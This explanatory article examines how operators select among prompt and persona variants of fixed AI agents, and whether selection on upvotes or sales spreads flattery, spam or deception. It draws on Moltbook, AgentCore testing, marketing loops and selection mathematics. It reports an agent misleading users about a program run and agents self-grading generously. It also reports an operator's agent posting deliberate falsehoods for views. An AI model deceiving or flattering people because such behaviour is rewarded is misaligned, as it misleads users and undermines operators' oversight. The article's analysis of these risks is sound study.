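# How operators select AI agent variants without training, and whether selection alone produces flattery, spam or deception

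## What operators select when the model itself stays fixed

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading messages, browsing the web, running programs or posting in public. Its operator is the person or firm that sets it up and runs it. Most operators did not train the model they use. They rent access to one from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or download one. This base model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text, stay the same however many agents run on it.

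An operator can keep the model fixed and still change the prompt (the written instructions), the persona (the character, tone and values that the agent presents) and the scaffold (the software that supplies tools, memory, schedules and the order of steps). A variant is one complete configuration of the three. Selection means running several variants, comparing them by a metric such as followers or revenue, copying the best and dropping the rest. After a few rounds, the agents in use may behave quite differently from the original ones, even without any training. Whether they would come to flatter, spam or deceive simply because such variants score well is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on the setup.

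### An agent as a folder of text files

OpenClaw is a convenient case because almost everything an operator can change sits in one folder. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released this open-source agent program in November 2025. It has no language model of its own, and *How do AI agents talk about science and research* (Wieczorek, 2026) lists Claude, ChatGPT, Mistral and DeepSeek among the outside models it can use. The folder holds Markdown files, which are plain text with light formatting. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out that operators can change the agent's behaviour by editing these files, without compiling or deploying anything.

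OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the official guide to the folder, describes what each file is for. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, such as rules, priorities and how to use memory. SOUL.md holds persona, tone and boundaries. The optional MEMORY.md holds facts and decisions that should outlast a session. HEARTBEAT.md held a short checklist for background runs, which a timer starts without a message from anyone. The older edition of *Agent workspace* and the early research on OpenClaw agents mention this file, but the program no longer reads it. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, scheduled jobs have replaced it, with a default check every 30 minutes.

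When a session starts, OpenClaw pastes the main files into the system prompt, the text a model receives before any user's message. By default it cuts off a long file at 20,000 characters. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent can also edit these files with its own tools, so it can change its instructions while it works.

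OpenClaw's default persona, the *SOUL.md template*, includes an instruction to skip openings like "Great question!" and the words "Not a sycophant." If an operator starts from this template, selection would have to delete or outweigh that text to produce flattery. The text is a weak barrier, though, because an agent can drop the opening compliment and still agree with a false claim.

*When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, describes agents of this kind as having "delegated agency", meaning that the people who write the files determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, within limits shaped partly by the base model and the platform. This claim is based on how the software works, without a measurement of how much behaviour changes when the text is changed.

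### Moltbook and its karma

Many OpenClaw agents post on Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Agents write posts, comment and vote in topic boards called submolts, while people are meant only to read. Each agent has a running score called karma. By the rule that Wieczorek gives, every upvote adds one point and every downvote takes one away:

karma = total upvotes − total downvotes

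Because the score is a sum, a hundred posts that net two points each earn more karma (200) than one excellent post that nets 150. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, describe a karma-based leaderboard on the home page. Readers can also sort the feeds by "Hot", "New" or "Top", so votes affect which posts other agents come across.

An agent registers on Moltbook with an API key (a password for programs), and linking it to a human operator is optional. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the joining instructions had agents fetch a page from the site every four hours or more and follow it. So part of what an agent did on Moltbook came from the site's owner, not the agent's operator.

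Fortune (2026) reported about 17,000 human owners behind some 1.6 million agents, or roughly 94 agents each. If owners ran that many, they could compare many variants. But agents are easy to register, and far fewer post. 10a Labs collected posts from about 39,500 agents over the first seventeen days. According to Fortune, Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz, who had gained the ability to pose as any agent and edit any post, warned that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given message. Early karma totals may well combine votes on posts by agents with votes on posts by people.

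Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March 2026 and took its team into Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The site is still running. It counted 2,852,409 agents on 3 March and 2,895,874 in early June, when it listed only 206,839 of them, about 7 percent, as human-verified. The total had nearly stopped growing by then, and commenting had dropped much earlier. Chen and colleagues found a mean of 31.7 comments per post in the first eleven days and 1.7 in the week from 10 February, when more than half of posts got none. Agents also vote less readily than people on Reddit do, according to work that Wieczorek reviews, so an operator who compares two variants on a handful of votes may well pick the one that got lucky rather than the better one.

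### Changing weights and choosing configurations

To distinguish selection from training, let P(y | x, c; θ) be the probability that an agent produces output y in situation x, given its configuration c and the base model's weights θ.

Gradient training changes θ. The trainer defines a loss L, a number that is high when the model's outputs are bad by some standard. A computer then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight grew very slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

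θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here ∇L is the list of those slopes and η sets the step size. After many steps the trainer has a different model, and the change affects every agent that runs on it.

Selection leaves θ alone. Suppose an operator's agents use configurations c₁ to cₙ, and a share pᵢ of them runs configuration cᵢ. The behaviour that the public meets is the average

Σ pᵢ · P(y | x, cᵢ; θ)

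and selection acts only on the shares. Take two variants in equal numbers, one that flatters in 10 percent of its replies and one that flatters in 40 percent. The average is 25 percent. If the second brings more return visits and the operator moves every agent over to it, the average becomes 40 percent, and not a single weight has changed.

Selection also uses less information from each result than gradient training does. A gradient contains a separate correction for every weight, while a karma total or sales figure is one number for a whole configuration and doesn't show which sentence in SOUL.md contributed to it. Selection can choose only among variants that a person or language model has already written, so if none of them flatters, it can't favor flattery until a rewrite introduces it.

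Switching the base model is a common change that falls between the two. An OpenClaw operator can switch an agent from Claude to DeepSeek, so that it runs on different weights without any training by the operator. Comparing variants on different base models cannot isolate the effect of their prompts, so a clean comparison keeps the base model constant.

### How a folder of prompts meets Lewontin's conditions

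In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (heredity), and some kinds leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). None of them requires genes, so anything that meets all three can evolve, including text files.

Operators can easily produce variants. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* includes a prompt that tells the agent to rewrite its own persona file with stronger opinions and less hedging. The guide also repeats OpenAI's advice to iterate on prompts, pin versions and evaluate them, steps that make up most of a breeding programme. Any change made in copying, by a person or a language model, is a mutation. A model rewriting the file may change it in the same direction each time, perhaps toward bolder or warmer text, and this mutation bias would shift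 the variants even if nobody selected among them.

Text can be copied exactly, so passing an agent's traits to a new copy looks easy. OpenClaw recommends keeping the folder in git, a system that stores past versions of files, and cloning it to move the agent to a new machine. Nous Research, which makes the agent program Hermes, offers a tool that imports SOUL.md and converts OpenClaw's memory files, so an operator can switch scaffolds and keep the persona. Zhang and colleagues mention EvoMap, a service built for sharing and inheriting agent strategies.

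But Lewontin's condition concerns resemblance in traits, which are copied less exactly than the files. Two agents with the same SOUL.md give similar but not identical replies, because the model samples its words with some randomness and each agent has different conversations. OpenClaw also stores credentials, general settings and session records outside the folder, and since HEARTBEAT.md was retired, a scheduled job has set the timetable instead of a file in the folder. A clone may therefore keep its parent's voice but lose its posting schedule. It also inherits some of its parent's experience, which animals mostly do not, because MEMORY.md contains notes the parent acquired while running.

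Differential reproduction depends on people, because a high-karma agent leaves no descendants until an operator clones its folder and lets other variants lapse. Rival operators can imitate what they see on the leaderboard, but OpenClaw advises keeping the folder private, so they would be copying only the posting style, without the file behind it. Nobody can tell from karma figures alone how many operators clone or imitate agents. Where someone does act on the scores, all three conditions hold and the mix of agents should change, at a speed and in a direction that depend on the metric.

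### Flattery, spam and deception as measurable traits

To detect such a change one has to count the trait in question, which rules out definitions that rest on taste.

Flattery is agreement or praise beyond what the facts warrant, so an accurate verdict delivered warmly doesn't count. Testers can measure it by comparing an agent's responses with the facts. For agreement, a tester can ask an agent a question with a known answer twice, once neutrally and once with the user insisting on a wrong answer, and count how often the agent switches to the user's answer. For praise, the tester can submit work of known quality and check whether the agent overrates it.

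Spam is repetitive or high-volume posting of low value to readers. Chen and colleagues counted a post as spam if it matched keywords typical of cryptocurrency promotion, such as "mint" and "token", or had fewer than 30 characters. This flagged 5,024 of the 236,104 posts that were still on Moltbook in mid-February, after the platform had deleted 57,093 others. The measure is easy to apply and repeat, but crude. "Token" also means a unit of text that a language model processes, so an innocent post about running costs could match. The measure would miss a long, fluent message that one agent publishes fifty times in slightly different words. Counting near-duplicates and posts per account fits the definition more closely.

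Deception, meaning statements intended to create a false belief, is the hardest to count because it depends on intent. A false statement may be an honest error, and people disagree about whether a language model intends anything. Selection makes this harder, because an operator who keeps the best-selling variant without reading its conversations may not intend deception either. A workable substitute is to count a message as deceptive if it contradicts a document or tool result the model had been given and would lead the reader to believe the opposite. Wieczorek cites safety research in which OpenClaw misled users about what had happened while a program ran. In such cases, comparing the message with the program's log can settle whether it counts.

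10a Labs used a language model to sort 228,684 Moltbook posts and labelled 12.88 percent "manipulative", a broad class that covers love-bombing, false authority and manufactured urgency. The percentage doesn't estimate how often agents deceive, because the class includes some flattery and some posts that are neither flattery nor deception. Human reviewers disagreed with the labels most often in this class, and *When Agents Talk* warns that it may include too many posts.

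### Which evidence bears on the question

Direct evidence would come from an experiment on selection itself. An experimenter would score several variants built on one base model, copy the winners with small changes, and repeat, then compare the rates of flattery, spam or deception in the first and last rounds. The experiment would also need a control line of agents, rewritten the same way but with survivors drawn at random, because otherwise a rise could come from mutation bias or chance.

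Self-revision can look like selection from outside. OpenClaw's default persona file ends with an invitation for the agent to update it, and an agent that rewrites its instructions after reflecting on its results can change permanently without any rival variants. An agent may also change without reflecting. Zhang and colleagues built a replica of Moltbook and let OpenClaw agents come across misinformation during background runs. Routine saving carried the misinformation into long-term memory at rates of up to 91 percent, and it influenced later sessions at rates of up to 76 percent. Those are the worst cases, on a January 2026 version of the software, but they show that an operator who finds an agent changed after a month cannot assume that selection changed it.

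Experiments that train a model's weights on approval or sales show how a metric can affect behaviour when the pressure is strong. Their results may not apply when operators only select among variants of a fixed model, because training can produce behaviour that no prompt writer has proposed.

Two studies measured which topics attract engagement. Wieczorek compared comments and upvotes across 357 science posts and found that posts about the agents' own consciousness, being and ethics did well, while posts about human culture drew less attention. 10a Labs, with a much larger collection, found that engagement was highest around philosophy and identity. If operators selected on karma, their agents would probably talk more about themselves, which is neither flattery nor spam. But such a reward may have no effect for months if no variant exploits it or if operators aren't looking at karma.

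## How an operator tests variants and keeps the winner

An operator who watches the scores can repeat five steps: write several variants, divide the traffic or posts among them, read the metric, move everything to the best variant, and make altered copies of it to test next. Marketers have tested headlines and web pages in much the same way for years. With an agent, though, the text being tested affects every reply. A language model can also write ten new versions in a minute, so the operator spends most of each round waiting for enough results.

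### A round in Amazon's AgentCore

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers AgentCore, a service for running agents. AgentCore's A/B tests and automatic prompt recommendations became generally available in June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026).

A round starts from traces, the logs of what an agent did in real sessions. The operator chooses an evaluator, which scores each session on a measure such as whether the agent achieved the user's goal. The operator can also restrict the traces to bad sessions, such as those with a goal success rate below 0.5. A language model then reads the traces and returns a rewritten system prompt with an explanation of the changes. AWS's *Recommendations* calls the evaluator the "reward signal", a term from reinforcement learning, although this process doesn't train the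 model.

After checking the new prompt against prepared test cases, the operator can try it on the public. AWS's *A/B testing* describes a gateway in front of the agent that splits incoming sessions between the current version and the new one, in proportions the operator sets. Each session stays with one version. The service scores each session as it ends and reports each version's mean score, the difference between them and a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. AWS treats a p-value below 0.05 as significant. The operator then stops the test and routes all traffic to the winner. The last step in AWS's *How it works* is "Deploy the winning variant and repeat", and the next rewrite is based on the winner's traces.

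Customers decide what the evaluator measures, so the same procedure could reward correct answers or long visits. It is less suited to measuring return visits, because it assigns versions by session rather than by person. A user who comes back the next day in a new session may get the other version, and the operator could not clearly attribute the return to either one. A saved configuration can also include the name of the base model, so an operator testing prompts should keep the model the same.

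AWS promises in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026) that no recommendation ships without the customer's approval. But a customer can approve a prompt based on its score without reading any of the conversations it produced.

### Where new variants come from

The oldest method is to edit the prompt by hand. AWS's *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations to reflect evolving business needs* recommends taking each prompt through four stages (draft, review, active and archived) and giving it a named owner. It claims that most organisations apply none of the usual software controls to their prompts, and warns that small edits can add up to "drift that no one owns". Hand editing is slow, but the editor usually knows what a change was for. If someone adds a line telling the agent to praise customers, that person has introduced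 flattery deliberately, and selection can explain only why the line was kept.

A language model can rewrite prompts blind, without knowing what is rewarded, or with a target. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, used blind rewriting. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite a prompt "with variation", allowed it to add or remove sentences and constraints, and gave it no information about what the experiment rewarded. AgentCore's rewriting model gets the traces and the evaluator. With blind rewriting, only the keeping and dropping of variants can move prompts toward the metric, apart from any mutation bias. With a target, the rewriting itself can also do this. The model could work out from the traces that flattery scores well and make a prompt more flattering before any variants are tested against each other. That is closer to self-revision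 than to selection, and a loop that uses both will mix their effects.

Prompt search automates the whole cycle. The loop that Pilgrim and colleagues built is among the simplest, and it goes like this:

1. Make twenty rewritten copies of one short starting prompt for an agent that answers arithmetic questions. Give each agent a balance of 1,000 units.
2. Ask all twenty the same question, and pay each 100 units for answering.
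3. Deduct costs. In one market a wrong answer costs 500 units. In another, errors are free and each output token costs one unit.
4. Remove every agent whose balance has fallen below zero.
5. For each removed agent, pick a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round. Have the model rewrite the parent's prompt, and start the new agent with 1,000 units.
6. Repeat with a new question, for 25 rounds in all.

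The price list never appears in a prompt, and the agents receive no feedback and have no memory. The market that fined errors replaced an average of 0.74 agents a round, and the one that charged for tokens replaced 1.99, so the rules also affected turnover. Drawing the parent from the top five, instead of always taking the first, keeps some variety and reduces the effect of one lucky score.

Better-known tools use the same ingredients to optimise a task that an engineer has specified. Promptbreeder (Fernando et al., 2023) compares two prompts on a batch of problems and replaces the loser with an altered copy of the winner. It also evolves the instructions for making the alterations. EvoPrompt (Guo et al.) can combine parts of two good prompts before altering the result. GEPA, a prompt optimiser from 2025, is closer to AgentCore's method because a language model reads the record of an attempt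 and then revises the prompt. It keeps prompts that do best on at least one example, even if their average score is lower. LaunchDarkly, which sells software for controlling releases, has a beta feature that automatically searches agent configurations and uses a language model to judge them.

All these tools need a score that is quick to obtain. A program can mark a thousand arithmetic answers in minutes, whereas karma or sales take days to come in, so an operator who selects on them gets far fewer rounds. Some operators use a model's scores in place of the public's response. monkfrom.earth points out that in one marketing loop, a language model scored the copy that another had written. Agent Analytics' *Autoresearch Growth Skill* uses models to rank ideas in an inner loop, then waits for data on real visitors' behaviour before it starts the next run. The first kind of loop selects whatever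 the judging model scores highly, which may not be what people click on.

### How much traffic a fair comparison takes

Suppose an operator's current agent gets an upvote from 5.0 percent of the readers who see its posts, and a new variant would get 5.5 percent. The usual approximation for the number of exposures that each variant needs is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

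Here p₁ and p₂ are the two upvote rates. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference between equal variants, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which statisticians call the test's power. With the numbers filled in:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0520) / 0.000025 ≈ 31,200

So each variant needs about 31,000 exposures, or 62,000 for the pair. The formula squares the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times the traffic. Detecting a jump from 5 to 10 percent takes only about 430 exposures per variant. An operator with a small audience can therefore select reliably only on traits that make a large difference. If a little extra praise raises the upvote rate by a tenth, such an operator probably won't notice.

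Most operators get little data from Moltbook, because agents there vote and comment sparingly. Video platforms offer far more views, but the formula assumes that each exposure is a separate trial. Views of the same video aren't separate trials, because a recommendation algorithm may show it to a hundred thousand people or stop after two hundred. When an operator compares two styles of video, each video is closer to one data point, however many people watched it.

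### The luck of the apparent winner

Small samples also produce winners where there are none. Imagine ten identical variants, each with a 5 percent chance of earning an upvote on any post, and test each on 400 posts. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in one variant's measured rate, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.0109

or about 1.1 percentage points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the leader will show about

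0.05 + 1.54 × 0.0109 ≈ 0.067

That is 6.7 percent, a third higher than its true rate. Once the operator moves every agent to this variant, the rate will fall back toward 5 percent, and the operator may blame the platform or the latest rewrite. Testing the leading variant again on fresh posts would expose most such cases, because luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second.

Requiring statistical significance helps less than one might hope. If the earlier variants, with true rates of 5.0 and 5.5 percent, get only 400 exposures each, the measured gap must exceed about 3.1 points to count as significant. That is six times the real gap, so any winner that passes looks much better than it is. The test declares a winner about 6 percent of the time, and nearly one in five of those winners is the worse variant.

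Frequent checking adds to the problem. An operator who runs an ordinary significance test on two equal variants, checks ten times during the test and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will declare a false winner about 19 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent. AWS tells customers that they can look at AgentCore's results at any time without affecting their validity. If customers also stop as soon as they like the result, that is true only if the method corrects for repeated looks, and a homemade spreadsheet test does not make that correction.

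An operator still copies a false winner, along with every sentence in its prompt. If the operator looks for the reason it won, they may well credit something like a warmer greeting and write it into all later variants. Flattery could spread through an operator's agents this way even if it never brought in extra upvotes.

### Moving traffic before the test ends

A fixed A/B test gives the weaker variant its full share of traffic until the end. In the example with 31,000 exposures per variant, the operator loses about 155 upvotes this way (31,000 × 0.005). Bandit methods, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, reduce this loss by sending more traffic to the leading variant during the test.

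Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a common way to choose between variants. For each variant, the program keeps a range of plausible upvote rates based on the results so far. Whenever an agent is about to post, the program draws one value at random from each range and uses the variant with the highest draw. It updates that variant's range when the result comes in. A variant with few results has a wide range, so the program still uses it occasionally.

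If the lucky leader from the last example, with 27 upvotes on 400 posts, ran against one equally good variant that got the expected 20, Thompson sampling would give the leader about 85 percent of the next posts. More results will usually close the gap between them, but slowly, because the program collects little data on the variant it rarely uses. A fixed test sends more posts to weaker variants but gives a more reliable estimate of how much better the winner is.

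For flattery and deception, the speed of feedback probably matters more than wasted traffic. Upvotes and sales arrive within minutes or hours, while complaints and refunds may take weeks. A bandit that counts only sales could move most customers to a misleading sales agent before the first refund request. A fixed test that ran for a month would leave time for refunds to come in, but they would affect the result only if the operator counted them.

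### Marketing loops in 2026

An experiment in model training did much to popularize such loops in marketing. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let an agent adjust the training code of a small language model for two days. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster. The result on the larger model matters because it tested the improvements outside the setting in which they were selected. Karpathy then claimed that a swarm of agents could improve "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". His own experiment trained models, so it provides no evidence about selection among prompts. Marketers borrowed its procedure, in which an agent changes one thing, measures one number, and keeps or discards the change.

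*Growth Engine* is a package of instructions and code that adapts this pattern to email, blogs and social media. According to SkillsCat's *Growth Engine* page, it comes from marketer Eric Siu's repository. An agent can test up to ten variants at once. By default, each variant needs 10 results for email and general content, or 30 for blogs, LinkedIn and search. A variant wins if its p-value is below 0.05 and it beats the alternative by at least 15 percent. Winners are automatically added to a "playbook" that agents are supposed to consult before they write new content, so the package passes on a rule about content rather than a whole agent.

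The 15 percent threshold would usually reject a real rise from 5.0 to 5.5 percent, a relative gain of only 10 percent. It gives less protection against luck, since averages of ten results often differ by more than 15 percent. If an operator tests nine challengers against the current version at the 5 percent level, without correcting for the number of tests, there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference by chance.

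The fullest account by an operator comes from Oliver Henry, who works for the app-payments company RevenueCat. He installed OpenClaw on an old gaming PC, named the agent Larry and had it make TikTok slideshows for Snugly, his app for redesigning rooms. According to gu-log's annotated retelling of Henry's article (2026), within five days one video had reached 234,000 views and subscriptions were bringing in $588 a month. Larry kept its working rules in a file of more than 500 lines and rewrote it about twenty times in the first week as Henry reported what had gone wrong.

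skills.sh's *Larry's Marketing Experiments*, a file of the agent's own instructions, contains the rule "Double down on winners, kill losers". It lists an opening line about a landlord as a winner with 26,600 views, and one comparing $500 taste with $5,000 taste as a loser with 1,000. A single view count for each line is weak evidence, given how unevenly TikTok distributes views. ClawKit's *tiktok-app-marketing*, a registry page for the tool that Henry later released, advises users to collect 7 to 14 days of data before making major changes.

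In an interview for Profitable Founder's *How I Make Money with OpenClaw (+Free Skill)*, Henry said that the first video to reach 200,000 views brought no paying customers, so Larry added a questionnaire to the app's opening screens. Henry had connected the agent to figures for views, new users and payments so that it could tell whether the opening line or the app was weak.

He also found that mistakes attracted viewers. In one slideshow the oven and hob vanished between pictures, and it became his most popular because people rushed to comment on the error. Henry said that they sometimes got details wrong on purpose, for example by presenting a 1970s room as one from the 1990s. He doubted that the faulty kitchen had sold many subscriptions. This is the clearest case in his account of false statements raising the view count, and an operator who selected on sales alone might have dropped the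 trick.

Even so, Larry is mostly an example of self-revision. One agent rewrote its rules after seeing results, and the selection was among opening lines, not rival agents. The files also reflect Henry's own aims. The experiments file forbids spam and requires Henry's approval for every post, but it also lists "engagement farming" as something to test and includes an instruction to "pump $larry", a cryptocurrency token named after the agent. The file doesn't show whether those lines were added because of a test result or because Henry wanted them.

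Other people copied Larry's methods on some scale. Henry said that about 1,600 people were using his free tool by the time of the interview, and that one of them had gained a paying user within two days. ClawKit's *TikTok App Marketing* is a copy under another account, and it advertises "proven results" of $670 a month. New users adopt Larry's methods because of that claim, though their products and audiences differ from Henry's.

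The money is harder to interpret than the views. According to the gu-log retelling, Larry made more than $4,000 in a week, far more than subscriptions of $588 a month could supply. Henry explained in the interview that he had also earned money from the token and from affiliate links in his article, and the article's popularity boosted both. An operator who selected on total income that week would have rewarded a popular article about the agent as much as the agent's work.

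Other reports are even weaker. jc-aiwiki summarises a video in which an unnamed agency says that a keep-or-discard loop nearly doubled one client's replies to sales emails, from 10.71 to 20.71 per 1,000. About 2,400 emails per version are enough to detect a difference that large, so the claim is plausible, but it is second-hand and comes from a firm with services to sell. Henry's figures are also self-reported, and without a comparison group there is no way to separate the loop's effect from slideshows doing well on TikTok that month. Operators whose loops achieved nothing have little reason to publish. The public record is good evidence that people run these loops, but it contains little reliable evidence of how well they work or how they affect an agent's honesty.

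### EvoMap and inherited strategies

On EvoMap, agents do some of the copying themselves. *Behind EvoMap* (2026) compares EvoMap's two parts to Git and GitHub. A program called Evolver develops solutions on the operator's machine, and a central Hub stores those that agents publish. When an agent gets a task, it searches its local store, then the Hub, and writes a new solution only if neither has a match. Agents publish only if sharing is switched on.

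The inherited unit is a Gene, a short text. *From Procedural Skills to Strategy Genes* (2026) describes it as containing keywords that determine when it applies and a brief ordered strategy, including things to avoid. A Capsule holds a solution made under a Gene's guidance, and an EvolutionEvent records the results and the parent Genes. These records give researchers a family tree, which operators who copy folders by hand rarely keep. Genes can also move between base models, so a strategy can outlast the model that produced it. *LongWoF-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a Gene produced by Claude Opus that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview or MiniMax M3 could then use without seeing the trial and error behind it.

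Two filters decide what spreads. Before publishing, an agent tests its solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and assigns the performance score itself, so a generous grader has an advantage. The Hub then ranks what it receives. EvoMap's *Genome Evolution Protocol (GEP)* gives the weights as 35 percent for intrinsic quality, 30 for usage, 20 for social signals and 15 for freshness. If the parts simply add up on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

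0.35 × quality + 0.30 × usage + 0.20 × social signals + 0.15 × freshness

Half the weight goes to popularity, measured by usage and social signals, so an early lead can keep a Gene on top. If two Genes both have 0.5 for freshness, an excellent but little-known one with 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for both usage and social signals scores 0.49 overall, while a mediocre but popular one with 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for both usage and social signals scores 0.70.

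EvoMap's evidence that the system works comes from its own report that an OpenClaw agent rose from 9.1 to 18.57 percent on CritPt, a physics benchmark, over five versions. Physics problems have answers, so anyone can check a strategy against them. But EvoMap also describes Evolver as choosing "personality traits" in each cycle, and these have no correct answers to check against, so popularity may count for more in choosing them.

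## How rewarded traits spread and carry other traits with them

An operator who repeatedly copies the best variants is working much like a plant or animal breeder. The mathematics biologists developed for breeding and natural selection applies to prompts with few changes. It gives the number of rounds a better-scoring variant needs to take over, and the chance that it is lost to bad luck first. It also predicts what happens to traits that nobody rewards. That prediction matters most here because few operators set out to reward flattery or deception. They reward upvotes or sales, and other traits may spread along with the traits that earn those rewards.

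### The odds of a favoured variant

Suppose that a share p of an operator's agents runs a favoured variant and the rest run an older one. Each round, a favoured agent leaves 1 + s copies for every copy that an older agent leaves. Biologists call s the selection coefficient. If s is 0.10, the favoured variant leaves 110 copies for every 100 from the same number of older agents. Its share in the next round is

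p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

The denominator keeps the two shares adding up to 1. The rule becomes simpler with odds, the favoured share divided by the rest:

p′ / (1 − p′) = (1 + s) × p / (1 − p)

So the odds multiply by 1 + s in each round, and by (1 + s)ᵗ over t rounds. Chevin (2010) points out in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* that a constant s produces an S-shaped curve, in which the share rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100 percent.

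A variant with 1 percent of the agents has odds of 1 to 99, and one with half of them has odds of 1 to 1. To get from the first figure to the second, the odds must grow 99-fold, which takes

t = ln 99 / ln(1 + s)

rounds. That is about 48 rounds if s is 0.10 and 11 if s is 0.50. In the slower case the variant needs about 25 rounds just to reach 10 percent, so an operator who reads a few random conversations during that time may well miss it.

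The value of s depends heavily on the operator's copying rule. If two variants get upvotes from 5.0 and 5.5 percent of readers, and the operator divides the next week's posts in proportion to those rates, s is 5.5/5.0 − 1 = 0.10, and the better variant needs about eleven months to go from 1 to 50 percent. If the operator instead switches every agent to the better variant, as in an A/B test, that variant takes over in one round. The gradual curve better describes many operators who occasionally copy one another, or a loop that replaces a few agents at a time.

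How fast a trait spreads also depends on the length of a round. With an advantage of 10 percent per round, a trait spreads seven times faster in a loop that runs daily than in one that runs weekly. Chevin warns biologists against comparing selection coefficients measured over different periods, and the same caution applies to agents.

The advantage s can also change with how common the variant is, which biologists call frequency dependence. Readers may enjoy a warm reply when most agents are curt but tire of it once every agent is warm. If the advantage vanished once 40 percent of agents were flattering, their share would level off near that point instead of climbing to 100 percent.

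An operator with good records can estimate s directly. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution*, a study of two bacterial strains competing inside fruit-fly cells, plots the logarithm of the odds against time and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the strength of selection. The same plot would work for the weekly shares of two prompts. A straight line would show that one prompt was gaining steadily, but not which of its traits was responsible.

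### How often luck decides

The formula for the odds leaves out chance. This matters little with thousands of agents, but an operator with ten can easily lose a good variant because of one bad week.

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out how often a new gene eventually takes over a whole population. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* gives the version for organisms with a single set of genes, which is the closer match for a prompt copied from one parent. For one new variant among N, it can be written as

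P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

This form assumes that each place in the next round goes to a copy of some current variant, drawn at random, with slightly better odds for the favoured one. With N = 10 and s = 0.05,

P = (1 − e^(−0.1)) / (1 − e^(−1)) ≈ 0.095 / 0.632 ≈ 0.15

The new variant takes over about 15 percent of the time. A variant with no advantage takes over 10 percent of the time, since each of the ten agents is equally likely to be the one whose descendants remain. A variant with a 5 percent disadvantage takes over about 6 percent of the time. Finding a flattering prompt in all of one operator's agents is therefore weak evidence that flattery helped them get selected.

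Selection has more influence in larger populations. Among 100 variants, one with a 5 percent advantage takes over about 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a variant with no advantage. Kimura derived his formula for large populations and small changes, so the figures for ten variants are rough. For 100 variants and a 10 percent advantage, the formula gives 18.1 percent, while the exact answer in *Bounds for survival probabilities* is 17.6 percent.

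A variant is also more likely to spread if a language model keeps proposing it. If each attempt gives a slightly favoured variant a 15 percent chance of spreading, at least one of ten separate attempts succeeds about 80 percent of the time. For a variant with no advantage, the figure is still 65 percent. What the rewriting model tends to propose can therefore matter nearly as much as what the metric rewards.

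An unstable metric adds another kind of luck. Kimura showed that a gene with an advantage on average can disappear even from a very large population if its advantage fluctuates enough. Suppose a variant gains 1 percent per round on average, but the gain varies between rounds with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. If it starts as 1 percent of a very large population, it has only about a 3 percent chance of taking over. A social platform that keeps changing how it ranks posts could similarly eliminate a posting style that does better on average.

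### Selection and rewriting in one equation

Copying with changes adds a complication, because a rise in flattery could come from the choice of parents or from the rewriting of their prompts. The geneticist George Price found an equation in the early 1970s that separates the two. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in this form:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

For agents, z is a variant's score on some trait, such as the percentage of its replies that flatter, and w is the number of copies it leaves. A bar marks an average over all agents, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one round to the next. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, the average of w times z minus the product of their averages. It is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies. In the last term, Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average among its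 copies, and E is the average of these differences, weighted toward parents with more copies.

The first term measures selection, and the second covers every other source of change. When a language model rewrites the prompts, the second term will consist mostly of mutation bias.

Imagine forty agents, ten on each of four prompts, which flatter in 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of replies. The average is 25 percent. The operator then runs 4, 8, 12 and 16 copies of the four prompts. The values of w are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, with an average of 1, and the covariance is

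(0.4 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 + 1.2 × 30 + 1.6 × 40) / 4 − 1 × 25 = 5

With exact copying, flattery would rise by 5 points, to 30 percent. But if the model rewriting the prompts lowers flattery by 3 points in each copy, the second term is −3 and the average ends at 27 percent.

Suppose instead that the operator keeps ten copies of every prompt, so there is no selection, and the rewriting adds 2 points to each. The average again rises from 25 to 27, but this time rewriting caused the whole increase instead of selection. An operator who measures only the two averages can't tell these cases apart.

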